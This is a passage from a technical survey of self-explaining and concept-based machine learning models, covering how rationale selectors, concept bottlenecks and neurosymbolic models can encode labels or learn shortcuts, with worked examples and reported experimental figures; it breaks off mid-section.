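Suppose a review has one word, which the selector includes with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). Let p be 0.5, and let the cost be 0.2 with the word and 0.8 without it. The derivative of the log probability with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.5 if the selector includes the word and −p = −0.5 if it does not. Multiplying each derivative by its cost gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4, which average −0.15. The average is negative, so raising θ lowers the expected cost, and training makes the selector more likely to include the word. A single sample can have the wrong sign, as 0.1 does here, so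 the estimates are noisy. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, a 2023 paper on the same type of model, instead obtains the mask with Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to a random choice, which allows ordinary training.

People had labeled the sentences in about 1,000 beer reviews by the aspect they discussed. Of the words that the best version selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. The model picks words that a person would expect, but these figures compare its selections with human labels, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's rules they measure plausibility.

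*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) shows that this model and several later ones fit the general formula for latent structures, which here averages the predictions over all possible masks. For each mask, the predictor may use only the features that the mask leaves visible. The models differ in their selectors and predictors, in how they limit the selection, and in what they put in place of hidden features. Without a limit, the selector could keep every feature, which would explain nothing. A text model can drop the hidden words, but an image classifier usually needs a value for every pixel. Many designers replace hidden features with zeros, which lets the predictor detect which features are hidden.

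### How a comma can carry the answer

Only the selected words reach the predictor, but the selector reads the whole review and can classify it itself. Suppose it classifies "cloudy, flat and sour." as negative and selects only the comma. When it classifies a review as positive, it selects only the full stop. The predictor learns to predict negative from a comma and positive from a full stop, so it becomes exactly as accurate as the selector. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes this code, along with one that uses the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other.

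The prediction depends on the comma, since swapping it for a full stop would reverse the label, but a comma is not evidence about beer. The selector determined the label from the words "cloudy", "flat" and "sour", which the user never sees highlighted.

A penalty on length encourages such codes, because a code can be as short as one token. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, consider selectors and predictors trained together under this kind of penalty. They prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. They also trained L2X, a published method of this type, to recognise handwritten digits from one selected pixel, and it was right 96.0% of the time. The choice of one pixel out of 784 can carry about 9.6 bits of information, more than the 3.3 bits needed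 to name one of ten digits.

A code can also hide a single important feature. In an example from *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate in cold weather, and of coffee and iced drinks in warm weather. The temperature matters every day because it determines which sales count. If the selector hides it only on warm days, the predictor can infer warm weather from the gap, and the explanation for a warm day leaves out the temperature. Jethani and colleagues tested three jointly trained methods on artificial data with a switch feature like the temperature. The methods should always have selected the switch but did so in only 24% to 62% of cases. In a hospital, the missing feature could be troponin, a blood marker of heart damage that helps determine which scan is most informative.

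### Preventing the code

One remedy, proposed in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, is to add a third network that predicts the label from the words the selector leaves out, and to train the selector to make those predictions less accurate. If the selector picks only the comma, the third network can still use "cloudy" to predict the label, which increases the selector's loss.

The researchers tested this on short reviews of a beer's appearance. They first gave the selector its own guess at the label as an extra input, which makes a code easier to learn. The selected words gave 87.0% accuracy and the leftover words 85.8%, so the explanation still left out almost all the evidence. Adding the third network lowered these figures to 85.3% and 73.6%. The leftover accuracy was still well above the 51.3% measured when the selection includes the whole review, perhaps partly because the selection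 was limited to an average of eight words, too few to hold every clue in some reviews.

Jethani and colleagues instead prevent the predictor from learning the code. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor trains on random selections that include each feature with probability one half, whatever the input contains. A comma then appears as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, apart from any real difference in punctuation, so the selector gains almost nothing by choosing it. The same kind of predictor can test other methods' selections, and in this role its name is EVAL-X. These are the results for digits, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time:

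| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE, another jointly trained method | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The comparison favours REAL-X because its predictor trains the same way as the evaluator, EVAL-X. In training, EVAL-X also typically receives about half of an image's pixels and almost never just one, which may lower its score on very small selections. Neither point can account for a fall from 96% to 11%, and one pixel is not enough to identify a digit. Two radiologists also ranked REAL-X's selections on chest X-rays well ahead of the others, though their ranking again tests plausibility.

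REAL-X has the drawback that its predictor must cope with any subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature. Ellinson and colleagues therefore train both networks together but fill the gaps with random values. If x_j is a feature, r_j a random draw from that feature's usual values and m_j a weight between 0 and 1, the predictor receives

m_j · x_j + (1 − m_j) · r_j

With a weight of 0, the predictor receives a temperature from another day, which does not reveal that the selector hid the real one. The draws ignore relations between features, so a predictor could in principle detect an implausible combination, such as a freezing day with high sales of iced tea. Ellinson and colleagues report no leakage in their experiments, including those with strongly correlated features. But their weights are harder to interpret than a strict selection, because a feature with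 a weight of 0.1 still partly reaches the predictor.

Senetaire and colleagues also recommend random filling, and tested it on images that place a handwritten digit beside a piece of clothing. The label depends only on the digit, so any selected pixel on the clothing is an error. When the selector kept about 10% of the pixels, roughly the share needed for the digit, random filling produced fewer of these errors than filling with zeros. It also did better than REAL-X's approach and three post-hoc methods.

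Other proposals change what the selector may choose. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, train the selector so that its selections resemble the full text, both in the features a classifier extracts and in the classifier's outputs. A lone comma would not meet this requirement. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a network that selects one feature at a time. If each choice depends only on the features already visible, the selector cannot use it to pass on information from the hidden ones.

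### Explanations that are small models

Some networks produce a small model and use it to make the prediction. In the self-explaining neural networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, it is a weighted sum:

f(x) = θ₁(x) · h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x) · h_k(x)

Each h_i(x) is a feature or concept, and θ_i(x) is its coefficient. An ordinary linear model uses the same coefficients for every input, but here a neural network computes them separately for each input. The user sees the features and coefficients, whose products add up exactly to the output, so the explanation for a single input contains no approximation.

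An explanation can be arithmetically correct without showing what the prediction depends on. Let F(x) be the output of any black box, h₁ a person's age, and θ₁(x) the coefficient for age. The network can set θ₁(x) = F(x) / h₁ and every other coefficient to zero. If the black box gives one 50-year-old a risk score of 2.0 and another a score of −1.5, the displayed coefficients for age are 0.04 and −0.03. Both explanations present age as the only factor, although age cannot explain why two people of the same age got different scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints their model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

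Their remedy is to make each coefficient predict what happens when its feature changes a little. Take the function f(x) = x², written as θ(x) · x with θ(x) = x. At x = 3 the coefficient is 3, so a user would expect raising x by 0.1 to add 0.3 to the output. In fact it adds 0.61, because the coefficient changes too. Training therefore includes the penalty

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖

where ∇f(x) is the actual rate at which the output changes with each part of the input, and J_h(x) contains the rates at which the concepts change. In the example, the penalty is |6 − 3| = 3. The age trick also incurs a penalty, because the score changes with features whose coefficients are zero. This makes the coefficients more trustworthy for small changes, but a user who asks what would happen if the person were 20 years younger needs to run the model again.

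Senetaire and colleagues compared self-explaining networks with selection models on artificial data in which they knew the relevant features. The self-explaining networks were worse at identifying those features and less accurate. The comparison used raw features, so the result may not hold for networks that learn concepts.

The contextual explanation networks of Al-Shedivat and colleagues also generate coefficients. In their poverty model, the satellite image can affect the prediction only through the coefficients for the survey answers. But if the image shows that an area is poor, the network could choose coefficients that produce "poor" for almost any survey answers. Jethani and colleagues warn that generated coefficients can encode the prediction just as selected pixels can. One version of the poverty model limits this by building every set of coefficients from a shared dictionary of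 simple models, but the network could still encode the prediction with just two entries if one nearly always gave "poor" and the other nearly always gave "not poor".

### Tests of dependence

An evaluator can change the displayed structure and see what happens to the prediction, or see how well the structure predicts the label alone. Each test leaves something open:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
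|---|---|---|
| Intervene: set part of z by hand | Whether that part affects this prediction | Whether it has the meaning the user gives it |
| Delete z | Whether the prediction changes without it | Whether the change comes from lost information or from an unfamiliar input |
| Swap z with another input's | Whether the prediction follows z or the rest of the input | What happens with combinations that make sense |
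| Predict from z alone | How much information z contains | Whether the model uses that information |
| Predict from everything except z | Whether z left evidence out | Whether the model used the leftover evidence |

To intervene in the room example, the evaluator changes the person's pose from seated to standing and recomputes the label. This is the most direct test of whether the pose mattered for a particular keyboard. A swap uses a pose from another scan, so the pose is realistic, but the body may end up inside a kitchen counter. For a swap, the evaluator should choose a scan with a different label, because two keyboards may both come with a seated person.

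Deletion is harder to interpret. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove features one at a time, measure the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and check whether larger coefficients go with larger drops. But a model trained only on complete inputs may react to the gap itself. An evaluator can avoid this by training a new model on inputs with gaps, but as Jethani and colleagues point out, the new model can then learn a code in which the selected features signal the prediction. For example, if the explanation selects a comma whenever the prediction is negative, the new model can learn to predict negative from the comma, and the test will wrongly rate the comma as a good explanation.

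A structure can contain information that the model doesn't use. Jiang's poses, for example, were informative by themselves but added almost nothing to the full classifier, so a predictor trained on the poses alone would have made them seem more important to the full classifier than they were.

In a strict bottleneck, the prediction has to follow z, so interventions and swaps reveal little about where the decision was made. The comma model passes both tests. It also predicts accurately from the comma alone, and its labels can be identical to those of a model that selects real evidence. Testing the leftover words exposes the problem because "cloudy" is still among them. The EVAL-X test also exposes it because a predictor that was not trained with the selector cannot infer the label from a comma.

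Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be faithful for every input, so they recommend measuring faithfulness for a given task or kind of input. An explanation may be good enough for film reviews but too unreliable for answering questions. For the room model, an evaluator could report how often the pose changes an object's label, separately for objects in clear view and half-hidden ones.

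Some designers now use these tests during training. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) trains a selector to pick out patterns in patients' records, partly by using predictions made from the selected patterns alone and from the remaining ones. Training therefore contributes to a good score on either prediction, so an evaluator would learn more from a test not used in training, such as swapping patterns between patients.

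## Structures made of named concepts, and the information that leaks through them

A selector can use a comma to signal "negative" because nothing in its training specifies what the selected words should mean. Concept bottleneck models leave less room for such codes because their encoders are trained to reproduce human annotations of named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "red wing". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design for modern neural networks and named it.

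The encoder computes concept scores ĉ = g(x), and the predictor computes the label ŷ = f(ĉ). For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist can read the scores and overwrite one, for example to check whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur.

### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes. In independent training, the encoder learns to reproduce the annotations, and the predictor learns to infer the label from the annotations themselves. The predictor therefore first meets the encoder's output when somebody uses the model. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the predictor then learns from its scores, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

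L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

where L_Y is the error in the label, L_C is the error in a concept, c_j is the annotation for concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

The value of λ matters because reducing the label error can increase the concept error. Suppose a change to the "red wing" score would lower the label error by 0.05 and raise the concept error by 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the total would fall by 0.045, so training makes the change. With λ = 1, the total would rise by 0.45, so training avoids it. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without regard to the concepts, and a very large λ amounts to sequential training.

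### Knees and birds

The X-ray experiment used 36,369 data points from a study of people at risk of knee arthritis, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The bird experiment used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the bird annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For example, if more than half of the crows had black wings in the data, they labelled every crow as black-winged.

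| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Bird species wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list leaves little out. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy, but joint training, which lets the model adapt the concepts to the task, recovered most of the loss. The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. When the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of scenery for training and another for testing, the ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the concept models between 48% and 50%.

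Current versions often match ordinary networks. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.1% accuracy in sorting illustrated news articles into four subjects, compared with 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck. On CUB, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports 77.6% for a jointly trained concept model and 77.4% for an ordinary network. The concept model had only 12 of the 27 groups of attributes, so either those were enough to tell the species apart or the concept scores contained information beyond the attributes they named.

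### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with their true values and recomputing the label. This changes what the model has inferred about the knee, but doesn't show what would happen if a surgeon removed the bone spur. For instance, swelling could help predict arthritis without causing it, and correcting the predicted swelling could still improve the model's grade.

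Correcting two concepts reduced the typical X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independently trained model had the lowest error, as expected, because its predictor had learned from true concept values. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

In the bird experiments, the predictor in the sequential and joint models receives each concept in log-odds, so a concept known with certainty would have an infinite value. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. Corrections then helped the independent and sequential models but not the joint one. A joint model whose predictor received probabilities instead did benefit from corrections, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, up from 19.9%.

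These experts were a program that looked up the answer, so they never made mistakes. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

### How a score can contain more than its name

Suppose that bird species A and B are equally common and both have red wings, so knowing that a bird has red wings doesn't help tell them apart. A model gives "has red wing" a score of 0.51 for every A and 0.53 for every B. A user would read both scores as a weak yes. But the predictor can compute the log-odds of B over A as 400 · (score − 0.52), which is −4 for A and +4 for B, and so assign the right species a probability of 0.98.

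This is leakage, because the predictor uses information in the score beyond what the score's name conveys. The usual check, concept accuracy, would miss it, since both scores are on the correct side of 0.5 and the accuracy is therefore 100%.

Leakage can also make a true correction produce a wrong prediction. A user who sees a red wing on a bird of species A may raise the red-wing score from 0.51 to 1. The log-odds then jump to 192, and the predictor assigns species B a probability of almost 1.

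Researchers measure leakage with mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the number of bits that knowing a provides about b. In the example, the true concept provides 0 bits about the species and the score provides 1 bit. Moreau and colleagues define task leakage for concept i as

max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label, here 1 bit. The red-wing score has the maximum task leakage of 1.

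A score can also leak information about another concept. Suppose that 0.51 goes with a hooked beak and 0.53 with a straight one, although red wings and hooked beaks are unrelated in the annotations. If a user corrects the beak score, the predictor can still infer the old value from the wing score. The measure for a pair of concepts is

max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) · H(ĉ_j)))

Both measures subtract one amount of information from another, so errors can hide leakage. A score that often misses red wings loses some legitimate information about the species, and this loss can offset the information it leaks. Almudévar and colleagues avoid this by choosing a property not on the concept list and measuring how much the scores reduce uncertainty about it, beyond what the true concepts already do. This requires annotations of the unlisted property, which a designer usually doesn't have.

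Two papers from 2021 gave the early demonstrations. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Margeloiu and colleagues examined heat maps of concept encoders and showed that a concept score can be accurate without relying on features specific to that concept. In some of their examples, the map for wing pattern or leg colour covered the whole bird. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the predictor can extract information about the label or other concepts from continuous concept scores.

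Moreau and colleagues found a similar pattern in their news model. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" was highest for sports articles, as it should be. But it also separated articles about food, music and technology from one another, though there is no reason for these topics to differ in athletic performance.

### Removing the leak

Independent training prevents the predictor from learning a code, just as a predictor trained separately from the selector cannot learn to read a comma as a code. Another remedy is to round every score to yes or no before it reaches the predictor, so that 0.51 and 0.53 would become identical.

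Almudévar and colleagues think the problem lies in the training objective, which requires each score to contain all the information about its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. A single internal score could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty that pulls each score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.53 differ by only 0.08 in log-odds, so noise of this size would hide the difference.

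The researchers tested the method with incomplete concept lists. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. Leakage here is the average percentage by which the scores reduce uncertainty about relevant properties missing from the lists.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary network (%) | Accuracy, standard concept model (%) | Accuracy, minimal model (%) | Leakage, standard (%) | Leakage, minimal (%) |
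|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| CUB | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AwA2 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The figures for the minimal model come from its strongest penalty. The MPI3D results show most clearly why leakage is a problem. The task was to recognise an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape, yet the standard model got 99.9% of the shapes right, with 100% concept accuracy. A user would have seen correct concepts beside a correct answer, with almost no connection between them. Without the leakage, shape accuracy fell to 24.9%, which Almudévar and colleagues regard as a sign of success.

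The evidence is weaker on photographs. Leakage on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one percentage point, about as much as results varied between training runs, and the researchers concede that removing it completely remains difficult on such varied images. Corrections did become more reliable on CIFAR-10 and CUB. Correcting many concepts could make a standard model worse, while minimal models with a low or medium penalty improved more than the alternatives, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, where there was little leakage to begin with, all the methods responded to corrections about equally well.

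Moreau and colleagues include an estimate of task leakage in the training objective. They give the predictor a flexible curve for each concept instead of a single weight, because they think a predictor that is too simple causes the encoder to add extra information to the concepts. On the news articles, their model's task leakage was 0.005, compared with 0.027 for independent training and 0.377 for an earlier method that uses a temporary side channel. Accuracy was 97.7%, 97.3% and 98.3% respectively. As the researchers corrected more concepts, only Moreau and colleagues' model kept improving, and the model trained with the earlier method got worse.

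Four subjects as different as sport and food are easy to tell apart, though. On the harder task of classifying 15 of the bird species, the low-leakage model reached 79.3%, considerably below the 91.3% of an unrestricted network. The "true" concept values for the articles also came from other neural networks, not people. Those networks compared each image and text with the name of the concept, so the corrections show that the predictor agrees with them, which may not be the same as agreeing with an expert.

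### The case for leaving it in

In the position paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga of the University of Oxford argues that designers should let information missing from their list of concepts leak through to the predictor, because they can't foresee every concept a task will need.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is

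I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where R is the unnamed part of the hidden structure. It means that R contains everything in the input X that helps predict the label Y and that the true concepts C leave out. The second, localisation, is

I(Y; C̄_i | R, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

C̄_i is the part of the structure that changes when a user corrects concept i, and −i stands for all the other concepts. The condition is that this part should add as much information about the label as the true concept does. In the red-wing example, the same number stores both the concept and the leaked information about the species, so correcting the concept also erases the leaked information. If the leakage were benign, the two would be stored separately.

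Even then, a predictor may ignore the named scores and rely on R. The proposed remedy is to add another term to the training objective:

L_int = average label error after setting every named concept to its true value

During training, the predictor thus repeatedly receives correct concepts alongside whatever R contains. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the correct concepts directly is simpler than encoding the same information again in R.

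To test this, he trained models on CUB with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained model, with very little leakage, classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts, 500 unnamed numbers and a strong L_int term reached 73.3%. Their concept scores were nearly equal, at 93.9 and 93.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The hybrid also responded better to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independently trained model with all 22 concepts corrected. Without L_int, large hybrids had hardly responded to corrections.

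He then compared which inputs the predictors weighted most heavily. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's top five inputs for a species were also among the strict model's top five. The overlap was 4.5 for two strict models that differed only in their random starting values, and 2.0 for a hybrid without L_int. He suggests that if the strict model is interpretable, the hybrid should count as interpretable too.

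The comparison of weights leaves out the other 500 inputs, which together can determine an answer even if none has a large weight. The gap in accuracy suggests they often do. The hybrid was right about at least a quarter of the test images that the strict model got wrong or could not have placed. Since both models had nearly the same concept scores, the unnamed numbers are probably the reason.

### A complete reason or a reliable handle

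The two sides agree that removing leaked information lowers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, but they disagree about what the user needs the concepts for. Almudévar and colleagues want the named concept to account fully for its score, so that the concepts can fully explain the label. Espinosa Zarlenga judges a model by whether its labels and concepts are accurate and whether correcting the concepts improves the label. He accepts concepts that explain only part of the prediction, as long as users can reliably correct the label through them.

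A birdwatcher who wants the right name and can see that the beak is hooked needs a way to tell the model so. Somebody checking that the model did not rely on the scenery behind the bird needs the complete reason for its prediction, because information about the scenery could be anywhere in the 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges the concern about such shortcuts but treats it as a problem of neural networks in general and does not try to refute it.

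He also argues that a model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This confuses explaining a prediction with explaining what makes the bird a particular species. A strict model's scores can't do the latter, but they can account for everything its predictor did, even when the prediction is poor.

The choice is easy when the concepts define the label, as with the arthritis grade, because the strict model loses little or no accuracy. It is difficult when the concepts cover only part of the task. A designer then has to decide whether to give up 26 percentage points of accuracy for a more complete explanation, and tests of correction alone are not enough to decide that.

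### When a user corrects only some of the concepts

Correcting a model's concepts can show whether they are a reliable way to control its predictions. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) finds that they often are not. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, so it refines his position more than it opposes it.

They prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, and still get much worse when a user corrects it. If the model gets a concept wrong 1% of the time, sufficiency can fall short by only 0.08 bits while a correction raises the average squared error by an arbitrarily large amount.

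Suppose a model computes an arthritis grade by taking an unnamed number z and adding 1 if it detects a bone spur. On one X-ray, the true grade is 2 and the model misses the spur. But z has come to compensate for such mistakes and equals 2, so the prediction, 0 + 2, is correct. If a radiologist then marks the spur, the prediction rises to 1 + 2 = 3, which is too high because z still compensates for the missed spur.

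L_int trains the model only on the state in which every concept is correct. A user who checks three concepts out of 50 leaves the predictor with a mixture of true values and guesses that it may never have met in training. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a term that penalises any single correction that makes the label worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

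They tested it on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. An order counts as harmful if the average error at any point is higher than before the first correction.

| Training | Change in error after all corrections | Largest rise in error along the way | Harmful sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2 |
| With L_int and L_mono | not given here | 0.0004 | 51.4 |

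Without either term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the error by 0.0198. L_int removed that harm, but nine in ten sequences still passed through a state that was worse than no correction. Adding L_mono reduced that share to about half, and accuracy stayed around 78% in every version. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of what the task required, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage.

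The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because it includes any rise in error, and the rises were small. But those rises are averages over all the test images, so the error could have risen more for some birds. The concepts were also chosen in random order, whereas in real use a person would pick the ones that looked wrong.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Much of this evidence comes from CUB, a dataset with its own problems. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trained classifiers on the human annotations of each photograph, without the image. The best classifier named 37.5% of the birds correctly, while concept models commonly exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, and an image can show degrees of evidence that yes-or-no labels cannot record. So 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap raises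 the question of where the concept models' additional accuracy comes from.

The majority vote explains a large part of this, because it gives every bird of a species the same list of attributes, including ones that the photograph doesn't show. These lists agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet concept models trained on them reach a concept accuracy of about 95%. According to the audit, a model can get that far above 82% only by predicting the attributes typical of the species, whether or not they are visible, which in effect means recognising the species first.

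This also affects the red-wing example. In a standard concept model trained on the majority-vote labels, a separate classifier identified the species from the decimal scores 69.0% of the time, and from scores rounded to yes or no 68.5% of the time. Rounding removed little information about the species because the overall pattern of yes-or-no answers was usually enough to identify it. In a model trained on annotations of individual photographs, rounding lowered the classifier's accuracy more, from 57.2% to 52.1%.

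To find out where in the image this information came from, the researchers limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. When the scores could depend on the whole image, the species could be recovered from them 72% of the time. This fell to 43% when each score depended on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, to 32% with 17-pixel patches, and to 16% with 9-pixel patches. Smaller patches also made the concepts less accurate, because some shapes and patterns don't fit inside them. Training the 33-pixel version jointly with the label raised species recovery from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

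Even when a concept score depends on only a small patch of the photograph, that patch can be in the wrong place. With majority-vote labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly came from the bird's head, which is a good clue to the species. Labels for individual photographs reduced this tendency. The researchers accept that some leakage can be benign, and they did not test corrections. But they point out that correcting a score assumes it represents what the user thinks it does. If the "curved beak" score has been tracking the species, a user who corrects it after looking at the beak gives the predictor a value that meant something else in training.

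In a last test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In concept embedding models, which have richer internal codes, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but someone checking the concept scores to find out why would have seen almost no difference.

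## Whether the structure means what it appears to mean

A prediction can depend entirely on a variable whose name does not match what it represents. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a green traffic light while a pedestrian is crossing. The pedestrian raises the car's "red light" score, and the car stops because the score is high. It would have driven on if the score had been low, so "red light" is a faithful explanation of the stop, even though the light is green. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this to introduce models that get the right answers from concepts with the wrong meanings. Intervening on the score would not expose the error, because the prediction does depend on the score.

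### Several meanings that fit the same data

A latent structure is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine what its variables stand for. Suppose a program learns to add two handwritten digits. A neural network assigns each picture a number from 0 to 9, and a fixed rule adds the two numbers. The program has two training examples, one with pictures of a 2 and a 3 and the sum 5, and the other with pictures of a 2 and a 4 and the sum 6. The individual pictures have no labels.

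If the network assigns the number a to the picture of a 2, it fits the data by assigning 5 − a to the 3 and 6 − a to the 4. Any a from 0 to 5 will do:

| Number for "2" | Number for "3" | Number for "4" | Answer to 3 + 4 | Answer to 2 × 3 | Answer to 2 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
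| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

All six rows give the right answer to both training examples, so training accuracy cannot be used to identify the correct one. A network that learned the row beginning with 1 would give 9 for 3 + 4. If a user asked why it gave 5 for 2 + 3, the program would display "1 + 4", which is how it got the answer.

A third training example, 3 + 4 = 7, would leave only the correct row. Training the same network to predict products as well as sums would also leave only that row, because no other row gives both 6 for 2 × 3 and 8 for 2 × 4.

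The table assumes that the network processes each picture separately. If it processed both pictures together, it could assign different numbers to the same 2 depending on the picture beside it. Six pairs of digits add up to 5 and seven add up to 6, so 42 combinations would fit the training data.

### Reasoning shortcuts

The adding program is a neurosymbolic model, in which a neural network recognises concepts and a rule written by people derives the label from them. Its usual probabilistic form is a strict bottleneck:

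p(y | x) ∝ Σ_c [c and y satisfy the rule] · p(c | x)

Here c is a combination of concepts, and the square bracket equals 1 if the rule allows that combination with label y and 0 otherwise. Designers often train such models without concept labels, which are expensive. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) describes an earlier consensus that the rule would ensure good concepts, and that any bad ones were accidents of training.

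Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed that the problem is more basic. They define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. If g is the true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network infers, and β the rule, then a network fits the data perfectly when

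β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Every α that satisfies this condition is a shortcut, except the one that leaves all the concepts as they are.

The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. There are four situations: neither, a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both. The network must infer "neither" when there is neither, but in each of the other three situations it can infer any of those three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 perfect solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. More driving data would not help, since the count already assumes the training data include all four situations.

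The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the training data, the training objective and the network's design, so a designer can try to change any of these. The car's rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so the network can swap them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to symmetries of this kind. A second task can break the symmetry. For example, an ambulance in an emergency may pass a red light if nobody is crossing. A network trained on both tasks has to tell pedestrians from red lights, whereas one that learned to swap them on ordinary roads could drive an ambulance into a pedestrian.

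Changing the objective may help less. Designers can require the network to reconstruct the picture from the inferred concepts, which stops it from merging two concepts into one. In the table above, this would exclude only the row that assigns 3 to both "2" and "4".

If the model were designed so that the pedestrian score could depend only on pedestrians and the red-light score only on red lights, just one of the 27 solutions would remain. This is easy to arrange for digits in separate pictures, because the designer can apply the same network to each picture. It is harder for a street scene, where the pedestrian and the light are in the same photograph.

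Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic model to add digits, using all 100 possible pairs, and kept only models that fitted the data almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these had learned shortcuts, but none had when the models processed the digits separately.

Separate processing was not enough when the data were incomplete. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100, for DeepProbLog, a system based on the formula above. The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all values of a concept about equally often.

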